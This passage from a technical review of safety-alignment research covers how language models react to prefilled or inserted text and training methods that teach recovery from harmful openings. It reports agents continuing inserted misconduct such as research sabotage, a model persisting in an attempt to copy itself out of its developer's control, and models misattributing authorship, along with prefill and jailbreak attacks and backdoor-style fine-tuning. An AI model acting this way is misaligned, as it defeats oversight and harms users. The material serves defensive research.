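The factor of 32 is partly built into the measure, because a model can resist a text that agrees with its preference only by abandoning that preference, which it has little reason to do. The result for style doesn't have this problem. Opus 4.5 also resisted more when it had held a preference more consistently before the test, while detection stayed about the same.

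The researchers also removed most of the stylistic cue by giving the model five of its own ordinary responses to imitate while it wrote the text for insertion. Detection by Opus 4.5 then fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%, while resistance fell by less.

Gemini 3 Flash reacted to opposed preferences but not to a foreign style. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing in the main test. Gemma could still detect a large enough change, since it flagged 96% of texts rewritten in cute internet slang.

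A further test used simple moral judgments and statements about topics such as seeking power. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its ability to tell inserted text from its own fell almost to chance. It blamed the question or said it had been overthinking, and almost never said that the inserted words weren't its own. So when a model breaks off a harmful prefill, it may be rejecting the content without recognizing that the text was inserted.

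### Transcripts of misbehaviour and of ordinary work

Wang and colleagues tested whether models continue misconduct presented as their own. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. They cut each transcript near the end of the misconduct and had other models write the next message as if they had written the earlier ones. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Far fewer responses acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 48%, and most models were below 10%.

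When asked who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of transcripts. This figure has no control, because the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had written such messages itself. A model that disowns all misconduct, including its own, would score just as well. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model may decline to continue a prefill because it is well aligned, recognizes the prefill, or suspects a test.

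Anthropic found much stronger persistence in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's 2025 system card reported that it would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's control once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic described the model as deferring too much to a past instance of itself. Newer models do not always resist prefills better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most measures of alignment.

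Wang and colleagues used ordinary transcripts of programming tasks, other agent tasks and everyday chats, which let them include each model's own work as a control. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model correctly identifies its own transcripts and how often it correctly rejects those of others, so guessing gives 50%. With a basic question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on programming, 50% on other agent tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41%, 73% and 74%. Listing signs of tampering in the question raised Claude Opus 4.6's programming score from 54% to 86%. This variation suggests that the models rely on cues in each transcript rather than a stable ability to recognize what they wrote.

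Some of these cues have nothing to do with who wrote the text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have written a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to remember the whole thinking process behind it.

Formatting can be just as misleading. When Inspect, the institute's testing software, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added tags that its viewer hid from the researchers but that Opus 4.5, the model being tested, could read. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks. Researchers therefore need to check the exact text a model receives.

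Models rarely mention tampering unprompted. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one assistant message in each of 198 existing conversations, using several methods. When asked only to continue the conversation, all 14 models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of responses. When asked to rate how suspicious a message was, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message higher than an original one about 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 had written neither message, so its ratings measure how well a message fits its conversation, not whether the model recognizes its own writing.

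### Certainty, plans and unfinished sentences

A model's predictions can change when it reads text it did not write, even if nothing in its own output shows this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open aligned models read the answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy, or uncertainty, when it read its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before alignment training. Among aligned models, the difference was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and grew with size.

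Part of the explanation lies in how a model reacts to unexpected tokens. The surprise S of a token is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. When a model samples its own tokens, the average surprise equals the entropy H of the prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the change in entropy from one prediction to the next, ΔH, roughly follows

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

where a is positive, so a token more surprising than expected makes the next prediction less certain. The constant β was near zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chats, where a model therefore becomes more certain after a token that is no more surprising than expected. Shifting the network's activations towards its internal representation of high surprise also raised entropy, which suggests that surprise is a cause of the uncertainty.

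A prefill can also conflict with something the model has already planned. Asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, aligned Llama-3.1-70B tends to choose the same one each time, which suggests that it has largely settled on a topic before its first token. When Asvin G. and Lindsey prefilled the answer to this prompt with "Haggis is", the rest of the response had higher entropy than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. This held in all eight subject areas they tried, while the base model showed the reverse. A model's own opening may therefore partly express a choice it has already made.

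Claude also seems to use its earlier plans to judge whether it meant to say something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models which word came to mind as they read a sentence, but forced the response to be a random word such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the models usually said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal representation of "bread" to the model's activations for the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the representation after the forced word did not have a similar effect. Lindsey stresses that such self-knowledge is still highly unreliable.

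Grammar can delay a change of direction too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case study, Claude recognized a harmful request well before it refused, but pressure to stay grammatical kept it writing until the end of the sentence (THE Journal, *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, 2025). Some responses in the preference tests look similar. In one, Opus 4.5 finished an inserted sentence praising colour-coded folders, then began the next with "Actually" and chose text labels.

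### How forced starts can mislead

A forced start can make persistence look weaker than it is with the model's own text. Suppose a model recovers from a bad start 20% of the time when it takes the text for its own and 80% of the time when it recognizes a prefill. If it recognizes 35% of prefills, the measured recovery rate is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 41%, about twice the rate for its own text. These numbers are invented, and the tests with prefilled answers suggest that recognition may change behaviour much less. Still, a model could pass a test with an inserted transcript of misconduct and then continue misconduct it had begun itself.

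Tests that use inserted text can also overstate how likely a model is to continue a harmful answer it began itself. A fluent harmful answer from another model may be far from anything an aligned model would write, so the aligned model's training may never have shown it how to stop partway through one. When it begins a harmful answer itself, the start may be more hesitant and easier to abandon. Tests that measure only the next few tokens can also overstate persistence, because the model may stop once it finishes the sentence.

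Most of the evidence on shallow alignment comes from small open models, for which recognition of prefills is probably a minor problem. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested flagged almost no prefills, and the difference in certainty that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured is slight in small models. Comparisons between old and new commercial models are less reliable, since newer models may recover more often partly because they are better at recognizing prefills.

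The most reliable test uses beginnings that the model itself sampled for the same prompt, as the experiments with failed reasoning did. This is difficult with harmful requests, because an aligned model seldom starts to comply. Researchers could draw very many samples and collect the rare harmful beginnings. They could also write prefills that imitate the model's style. Doing so nearly eliminated detection in the preference tests, but the content might still be unlike anything the model would write.

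## Objectives that teach recovery or protect the first tokens

Ordinary safety data contain almost no harmful beginnings for a model to recover from, so one remedy is to add some. Researchers have also proposed a loss that stops later training from undoing a model's refusals, a penalty for failing to recover, and special tokens that let a model delete what it has just written. These methods address different weaknesses, and a model trained with one method can do well on one test and badly on another.

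### Refusals that follow a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues call their additions recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful response, then learns to write the refusal:

loss = 0.2 · E[ − log p(r | x, h₁, … hₖ) ] + 0.8 · E[ − log p(y | z) ]

The first term covers only the refusal, so it doesn't train the model to write the harmful opening. The second term helps to preserve the model's other behaviour, because z is an ordinary request and y is the answer the model gave before this training.

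The number of tokens before the refusal, k, is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random whole number from 1 to 100. If k were always 10, a model could learn to refuse only at the eleventh token.

Qi and colleagues had no access to Llama-2's alignment data, so they trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further, in ten passes over 256 harmful requests. Afterwards, its KL divergence from the base model was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers. The table shows how its harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI changed. The tests in the last two rows don't supply the beginning of the model's answer. One adds to the request some text that a search algorithm has optimized to elicit harmful answers, and the other tries many sampling settings and keeps the most harmful response.

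| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Most harmful of many samples | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training and test openings came from different models, so the recovery wasn't limited to one model's style. General helpfulness fell only slightly. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

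Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the training text is incoherent, because the refusal can start in the middle of a sentence. But an aligned model rarely writes the prefixes these examples are meant for, and the small drop in win rate suggests that the damage is mostly confined to them. The abrupt switch may even help. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a harmful sentence before refusing, and a model that has practised switching mid-sentence would not have to.

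### Openings longer than those in training

The longest opening in these tests was 40 tokens, well within the training range. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took a Gemma-2-9B model trained with the same method and tested it on openings of 500 tokens, five times the longest used in training. It refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the set, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. This means the model learned something that doesn't depend on a fixed position, so I think their conclusion that recovery examples merely move the point of failure later in the response is too harsh. Still, failing on about half of requests is a high failure rate for a safety measure.

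The recovery was also easy to lose. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on summaries raised their model's harmful-response rate to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. But those tests used plain requests, which the model could refuse from the first word, whereas Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested recovery after an opening.

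Recovery examples helped Gemma less when the attack was in the request. Across four automated methods of rewriting harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.5% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 47% to 12% for Llama-2. A disguised request may keep a model from detecting that its answer is harmful, so the recovery behavior it learned isn't triggered.

Other training methods that target later positions also don't fully prevent harmful responses. In one comparison by Bach and colleagues, 44.5% of responses after a supplied opening were still harmful with their own remedy, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% with existing methods for preserving safety.

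### Keeping the first tokens in place

If safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, developers can also protect those tokens while a model learns something new. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss for this purpose:

loss = − Σ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log [ p(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁) / pₐ(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁) ] )

Here pₐ is the aligned model before fine-tuning, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient shows how the loss works. It is the ordinary next-token gradient multiplied by a weight of

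2 / (1 + ρ^βₜ)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model. At the start of training ρ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the update is the same as in ordinary SFT. As the token becomes more probable, the weight falls. If the token becomes less probable than it was, the weight rises towards 2. The next table gives the weights calculated from this formula.

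| Token's probability compared with the aligned model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 times as high | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times as high | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Training therefore soon stops changing the model's predictions for the second to fifth tokens, while the model learns later tokens almost normally.

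The weight starts at 1, so a few large early steps can break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore combined the loss with the gentler start that had already reduced the damage from harmless data. The table gives harmful-response rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary SFT | Ordinary SFT, gentler start | Constrained loss, gentler start |
|---|---|---|---|
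| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an always obedient assistant | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, phrase present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The constraint adds little to the gentler start when the data is harmless, but when the data is harmful, it is the constraint that protects the model. It still needs the gentler start, because with the constraint alone, the harmful examples raised the rate to 29.1%.

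The position of the constraint also matters. With β = 0.1 at every token, the harmful examples raised the rate to 86.2%. With β = 2 at every token, the rate was only 0.5%, but the model learned less from harmless data. It improved less than with ordinary SFT on summaries and database queries, and after training on school mathematics, the share of problems it solved fell from 25.5% to 2.1%. When the constraint applied mainly to the first five tokens, the model solved 37.4% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary SFT, and came within two points of ordinary SFT on summaries and database queries. Gemma-7B lost no accuracy in mathematics with this version.

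This loss preserves shallow alignment without deepening it. A model whose first tokens stay the same will still refuse plain requests, but the loss doesn't teach it to recover from a harmful opening. The loss also works only when the model's owner controls the training, as when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. Someone who has the model's parameters can use an ordinary loss instead. Combining the constraint with recovery examples didn't consistently improve on the constraint alone. After training on harmful examples, the rate was 5.2% with both and 4.6% with only the constraint.

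### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples assume that the response goes wrong at the start. Lyu and colleagues put harmful text after part of a refusal instead, and by their measure, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. So a model tends to follow the direction of its most recent text, which is usually, but not always, the direction set by its first tokens. The inference account predicts this, because once a text has switched from refusing to complying, its latest sentence is better evidence of what comes next than its first.

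Lyu and colleagues therefore train the model to recover from many positions, with a method they call adversarial safety alignment. For each request, they cut the refusal at 32 random positions and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful response at each cut. They then calculate a margin for each of the 32 prefixes:

margin = average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation − average log-probability per token of the likeliest refusal phrase

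The method chooses from four refusal phrases. Suppose the two averages are −0.8 and −2.5 at one position, and −1.0 and −1.5 at another. The margins are 1.7 and 0.5, so the model favours the harmful continuation more strongly at the first position. The method picks the position with the largest margin and trains the model to write the whole refusal from there. As in Qi and colleagues' method, a second loss term on ordinary requests preserves other behaviour.

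They compared training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on the same 256 requests with plain refusals, with refusals after a harmful opening, and with the new method. The table gives harmful-response rates for harmful text of four lengths.

| Place and length of the harmful text | Plain refusals | Recovery from the start | Recovery from the worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a refusal, 25 tokens | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
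| Within a refusal, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Within a refusal, 75 tokens | 83.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| Within a refusal, 100 tokens | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| At the start, 25 tokens | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| At the start, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| At the start, 75 tokens | 81.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| At the start, 100 tokens | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

More training on plain refusals did not produce recovery. Practice at the start carried over only partly to later positions, leaving rates of 18% to 34%. The new method reduced them to 3% to 6%.

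When the harmful text came at the start of a response, the new method did worse than ordinary recovery examples at every length on Gemma-2-9B, with rates of 13.8% to 29.2% against 7.1% to 22.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were about equal for short openings, and the new one did better for long ones. A plausible reason for the weakness is that the positions of the harmful text are spread evenly over refusals that can be hundreds of tokens long, so in training it almost always follows some refusal text. A model could partly learn to repeat a refusal already in its prefix, which doesn't help when the response starts harmfully. Mixing both kinds of example might avoid this, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test it.

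These results also come from a narrow test. Like the one used by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, it only checks for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. A model can use such a phrase and still go on to help, as Mistral did when its warnings and its harmfulness rose together. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to recovery examples, because their harmful openings were always 50 tokens long, while Qi and colleagues used random lengths. It also doesn't show that choosing the worst position matters, because Lyu and colleagues report no comparison with a single position chosen at random.

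The new method also helped against attacks made through the request. The attack that searches for optimized text succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 34.5%, and the success rates of three other attacks fell from between 0.5% and 7.5% to 1% or less. These tests compared the new model only with the original, so training on recovery examples might have worked as well. The paper gives no results on helpfulness or unneeded refusals, and it describes the method as a first attempt rather than a finished defence.

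### A penalty for failing to recover

Young builds recovery into the objective itself, because the standard reward gives no signal at positions where harm is already settled. The new objective to minimize is

λ · E[Harm(y)] + μ · E_Q[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (1 − P(recovery token at t)) ] + KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first and last terms are the usual ones. In the middle term, Q is a collection of harmful beginnings, and recovery tokens are words such as "Sorry" that suggest the model is changing direction. μ sets the size of the penalty, and γ ≤ 1 can reduce it at later positions.

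Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution adds b = μγᵗ⁻¹, the penalty at that position, to the base model's log-odds of a recovery token. This multiplies the odds by eᵇ, which is about 148 when b is 5, so a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.13. A model with a 13% chance of recovering at each of 20 successive positions would recover at least once 94% of the time, compared with 2% of the time if the chance were 0.1% per position.

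This costs KL divergence. If the base model's probability is q and the new one is q′, the cost at that position is

b · q′ − log( 1 − q + q · eᵇ )

The table applies both formulas to three starting probabilities.

| Base model's probability of a recovery token | Probability with b = 5 | KL cost | b needed to reach 50% | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 4.6 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 6.9 | 2.76 |
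| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 | 13.8 | 6.21 |

The penalty does little where the base model almost never recovers, which may be the case deep inside a harmful answer. With γ = 1, the penalty is the same at every position, so the total penalty grows with the length of the response. A smaller γ limits the total but also limits how far into the response the penalty has much effect. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that starts at 5 falls to 1.8 after 100 tokens, where it raises a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.006. Young expects that deeper alignment may therefore reduce a model's fluency or knowledge.

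These figures assume that the penalty and the KL term weigh each prefix equally. In the objective as written, the penalty uses prefixes from Q, while the KL term uses prefixes the model writes itself. Young notes in an appendix that this difference multiplies b by the ratio of a prefix's frequency in Q to its frequency in the model's own output. An aligned model rarely writes harmful beginnings, so the ratio can be very large, and a model at the optimum would then recover almost every time.

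Nobody has reported an experiment with this objective, and training might approach the optimum very slowly. The penalty depends on the probability of recovery, q, so its gradient with respect to the log-odds is bq(1 − q). When q = 0.001, that is about 0.001b. Training on recovery examples uses the logarithm of q instead, which gives a gradient of 1 − q, or almost 1. Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for such examples, but the examples provide a far stronger signal early in training. They also teach a complete refusal, whereas a model could avoid the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then carrying on.

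### Deleting a bad start

A late refusal doesn't take back what a response has already revealed. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a special reset token. When the model writes this token, the surrounding program shows the user only what follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's input, where it may help the model write a safer second response.

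The first training stage, SFT, teaches the model to follow an unsafe opening with the reset token and a safe response. A safety classifier selects openings that are already recognizably unsafe. As with recovery examples, the loss excludes the opening. In the second stage, DPO, the preferred response consists of an unsafe opening, the reset token and a safe answer, and the rejected response continues the same opening to its unsafe end. The shared opening cancels in the DPO loss, so the comparison trains only the choice between resetting and continuing.

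They trained two base models this way and tested them on 1,033 harmful requests. The baseline models went through both training stages on the same data, but without resets.

| | Llama-3-8B, baseline | Llama-3-8B, with resets | Gemma-2-2B, baseline | Gemma-2-2B, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, greedy decoding | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Unsafe responses, sampling | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
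| Unsafe responses after a prefilled opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |

SFT alone had little effect. Llama used the reset token in 0.2% of its responses to the harmful requests after SFT, and in 49.9% after DPO. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that OLMo recovered better after its DPO stage, where the training data could also contain harmful responses.

The 49.9% reset rate is far above the baseline's share of unsafe responses, so many resets were probably unnecessary. The training data may explain this. To discourage needless resets, Zhang, Chi and colleagues used pairs in which the rejected response resets from a safe opening to an unsafe answer. A model can learn to reject such a response because of its unsafe ending, without learning that the reset was a mistake. On harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced output speed by about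 12%. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. General helpfulness scores rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

An attack designed to prevent resets still succeeded 21% of the time against Llama, and one that disguises requests in long prompts succeeded 37% of the time. With ten samples per request, Llama gave at least one unsafe response to 16% of requests, down from 66%. The same classifier helped choose the training data and judged the results on harmful requests, so its errors would affect both. Like the constrained loss, the method assumes that the developer controls the system, since a user running the model could read the discarded text.

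Zhang, Chi and colleagues doubt that resets would work as well for factual or reasoning errors, which are harder to recognize than unsafe text. Evidence supports this doubt, since models often fail to notice their own mistakes even when those mistakes are presented as someone else's.

### Checking at any depth

A system can also interrupt the model mid-response, without changing its training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues pause a response at regular intervals and insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens as if it were starting a new reply. If these tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the response. Otherwise, it discards them and continues. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases with this method, compared with 47% to 61% after training on recovery examples.

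So an aligned model can often refuse even far into a harmful answer if it gets a fresh start, but not while continuing its own text. This resembles the finding that models correct a user's error more readily than their own. It also suggests that recovery training may only need to teach a model to act on the harm it already recognizes.

A second version reads the network's activations at the inserted marker and uses a simple classifier to decide whether to stop. It caught at least 99.7% of the same responses on Gemma, and still caught more than 99% of 100-token openings after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. Each check adds about 25 milliseconds. However, this version monitors the model and halts it, so its results don't show that the model itself has learned to recover. The first version depends more on the model's existing alignment and worked less well on models that were easier to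 attack, such as Qwen2.5.

### Unneeded refusals and interrupted answers

Teaching a model to refuse at any point in a response may make it refuse when it shouldn't. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that recovery examples often lead to refusals of harmless requests at double-digit rates. But in their own tests, Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0% of XSTest requests before the training and 12.8% after it. XSTest is a set of safe requests with alarming words. Refusal rates on seven standard benchmarks also hardly changed. They did find more unneeded refusals in Llama-2. The side effect seems to depend on the model, and a general measure such as AlpacaEval can miss it.

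Young points out that breaking off a response, even for a justified refusal, may sometimes be worse than finishing it and providing context. For example, an answer about a dangerous chemical reaction might stop just before the safety warning.

Discarding the whole response is also wasteful when only one phrase is at fault. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) raises this objection to full resets and trains models to go back to any earlier point and replace only the unsafe part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) refines the idea with two special tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete, so the model can continue without rewriting the whole faulty passage.

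Such local editing requires a model to identify exactly where a problem starts, and training a model to do it can make its answers to ordinary requests worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* trained a model on data made with the earlier method's procedure. A stronger model rated the trained model's answers to ordinary chat requests well below those of a model with standard instruction training.

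## Reinforcement learning from flawed beginnings

Recovery examples teach a model to copy a refusal that someone else chose. Reinforcement learning lets the model try its own ways of recovering from a bad start and rewards it when it succeeds. An aligned model rarely starts badly, so ordinary RL gives it little practice at recovering. Several recent methods therefore start the model partway through a response that has already gone wrong.

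### Why ordinary RL gives so little practice

Many current RL methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and score them against one another. A response with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of the response gets this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the whole group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) points out that such training can teach a model how to continue from a given state only through the continuations the model samples from that state.

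Responses that start badly and then recover can be very rare. In the constructed model with the retrained start, 1% of responses to harmful requests start without refusing, and 2% of those end as refusals. Among 16 responses to a harmful request, the chance of at least one bad start is 15%, but the chance that at least one response starts badly and then recovers is only 0.3%. Training on bad starts that don't recover makes harmful responses less likely, but gives the model no example of recovery. If all 16 responses begin from a bad start, the chance that at least one recovers rises to 28%.

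### Training on another model's reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, began by measuring how strongly one model's reasoning affects another model that continues it. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe and the safest of five distilled models and had other models continue from there. The table gives the share of safe final answers to 313 harmful requests.

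| Model | No words supplied | 200 words from Qwen-1.5B | 200 words from Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The smallest and largest distilled models serve as controls because each also continued its own reasoning. Their scores barely changed when they did, so supplying text had little effect by itself. The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest of the five, but its score fell the most, by 37 points. Qwen3-4B became less safe even when it continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, because that model is less safe than Qwen3-4B.

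Peng and colleagues' training method, RECAP, first appeared in October 2025. It uses 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the response starts with 500 words of another model's reasoning. After a harmful request, these words come from a weakly aligned model and lean towards helping. After a harmless request, they come from a copy of that model fine-tuned to refuse too readily. The model being trained writes the rest. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so it has to abandon the supplied reasoning to earn the reward.

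As with recovery examples, the loss covers only the tokens after the supplied prefix.

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary RL on the same prompts, using DAPO for both. The jailbreak tests use harmful requests disguised to get around safety training, but don't supply the start of a response.

| | Llama-8B, ordinary RL | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary RL | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
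| Safe on plain harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Safe after unsafe reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Safe on WildJailbreak | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Safe on Fortress | 68.9% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Helpful on XSTest | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Helpful on harmless Fortress requests | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Correct on MATH | 82.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

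The paper reports improvements over ordinary RL of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on over-refusal. These are relative gains, equivalent to about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct requests comes from the test with supplied reasoning, because ordinary RL had already made the models safe on plain requests. The jailbreak gains are better evidence of a general improvement, since the model starts those responses itself.

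Ordinary RL also improved recovery considerably, raising the share of cases in which Llama-8B was safe after unsafe reasoning from 45.1% before any training to 79.2%. These distilled models often begin to comply with harmful requests, so early in training they had many bad starts to practise on, unlike a model that already refuses nearly every request.

Scores on the mathematics problems stayed the same or rose slightly, even though these problems never came with flawed reasoning. Responses were about as long as after ordinary RL.

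Peng and colleagues also varied the supplied reasoning in a smaller experiment with only the 2,000 safety prompts, where they added it only to harmful requests:

- **Share of prompts.** Safety rose and then fell as the share grew from 25% to 100%. With flawed reasoning in every case, the model never practised starting safely by itself. Larger shares also led to more unneeded refusals.
- **Length.** Every length from 100 to 700 words gave better safety than ordinary RL. Results generally improved up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.
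- **Quality.** Supplying safe reasoning instead made the model less safe than ordinary RL did. The model could earn the reward by continuing the good beginning, so it had no need to learn to correct a bad one.

The trained models reconsider throughout their own reasoning, not only right after the supplied text ends. In the test with unsafe reasoning, 31% of the first signs of reconsideration came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning and 12% in the last quarter. On WildJailbreak, where the model writes everything itself, it reconsidered in 74.2% of responses after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after ordinary RL.

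### Training on the model's own unsafe reasoning

The beginnings RECAP supplies come from other models and stay fixed throughout training. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that these cover only a small part of the errors a model can make, and that a model's errors change as it learns. They therefore collect unsafe reasoning from the model being trained, during training.

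A guard model, a separate network trained to recognize unsafe text, labels each token of the reasoning. When the guard model labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, the method stores the reasoning up to the first unsafe token. The store holds the 256 most recent beginnings. Training starts new responses from them and uses plain prompts only when the store is empty. The reward is 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

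To test recovery, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the beginning of unsafe reasoning on WildJailbreak, cut off at different lengths. The reasoning came from the same model, probably before this training. The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Model and length of the unsafe beginning | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B, 50 tokens | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
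| Distilled Qwen-7B, 500 tokens | 13.0% | 19.8% | 45.0% |
| Distilled Llama-8B, 50 tokens | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Distilled Llama-8B, 500 tokens | 22.0% | 45.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 500 tokens | 43.4% | 40.6% | 83.0% |

Self-ReSET did best in every case, but the models still recovered less often after longer beginnings, especially the two distilled ones. This test paired the unsafe reasoning with a disguised request, so it was harder than the test on which RECAP reached 98%, which used plain requests.

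The RECAP figures come from a reproduction, because the original code was not yet public. On Qwen3-8B, the reproduction did slightly worse than ordinary RL on all four jailbreak tests, whereas Peng and colleagues report gains of about ten points for Qwen3-4B on two of those tests. The reproduction used different prompts and a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a graded safety score. The reward probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because RECAP still gained 9 and 11 points on jailbreaks when Peng and colleagues used a 0-or-1 safety reward on Llama-8B. RECAP's benefit may therefore depend on the model and the data.

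The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using a model's own errors, because Self-ReSET does three other things that RECAP doesn't. It cuts the reasoning where it first becomes unsafe, keeps replacing old beginnings, and uses stored beginnings whenever it has any. A cleaner test would collect the model's own unsafe beginnings once, before training, and compare them with borrowed beginnings of the same length.

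The guard model limits what Self-ReSET can learn, because training never starts from the unsafe beginnings it misses. In a check of 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94% of those the guard model flagged were unsafe, but it missed about 35% of the unsafe ones.

### Wrong beginnings in mathematics

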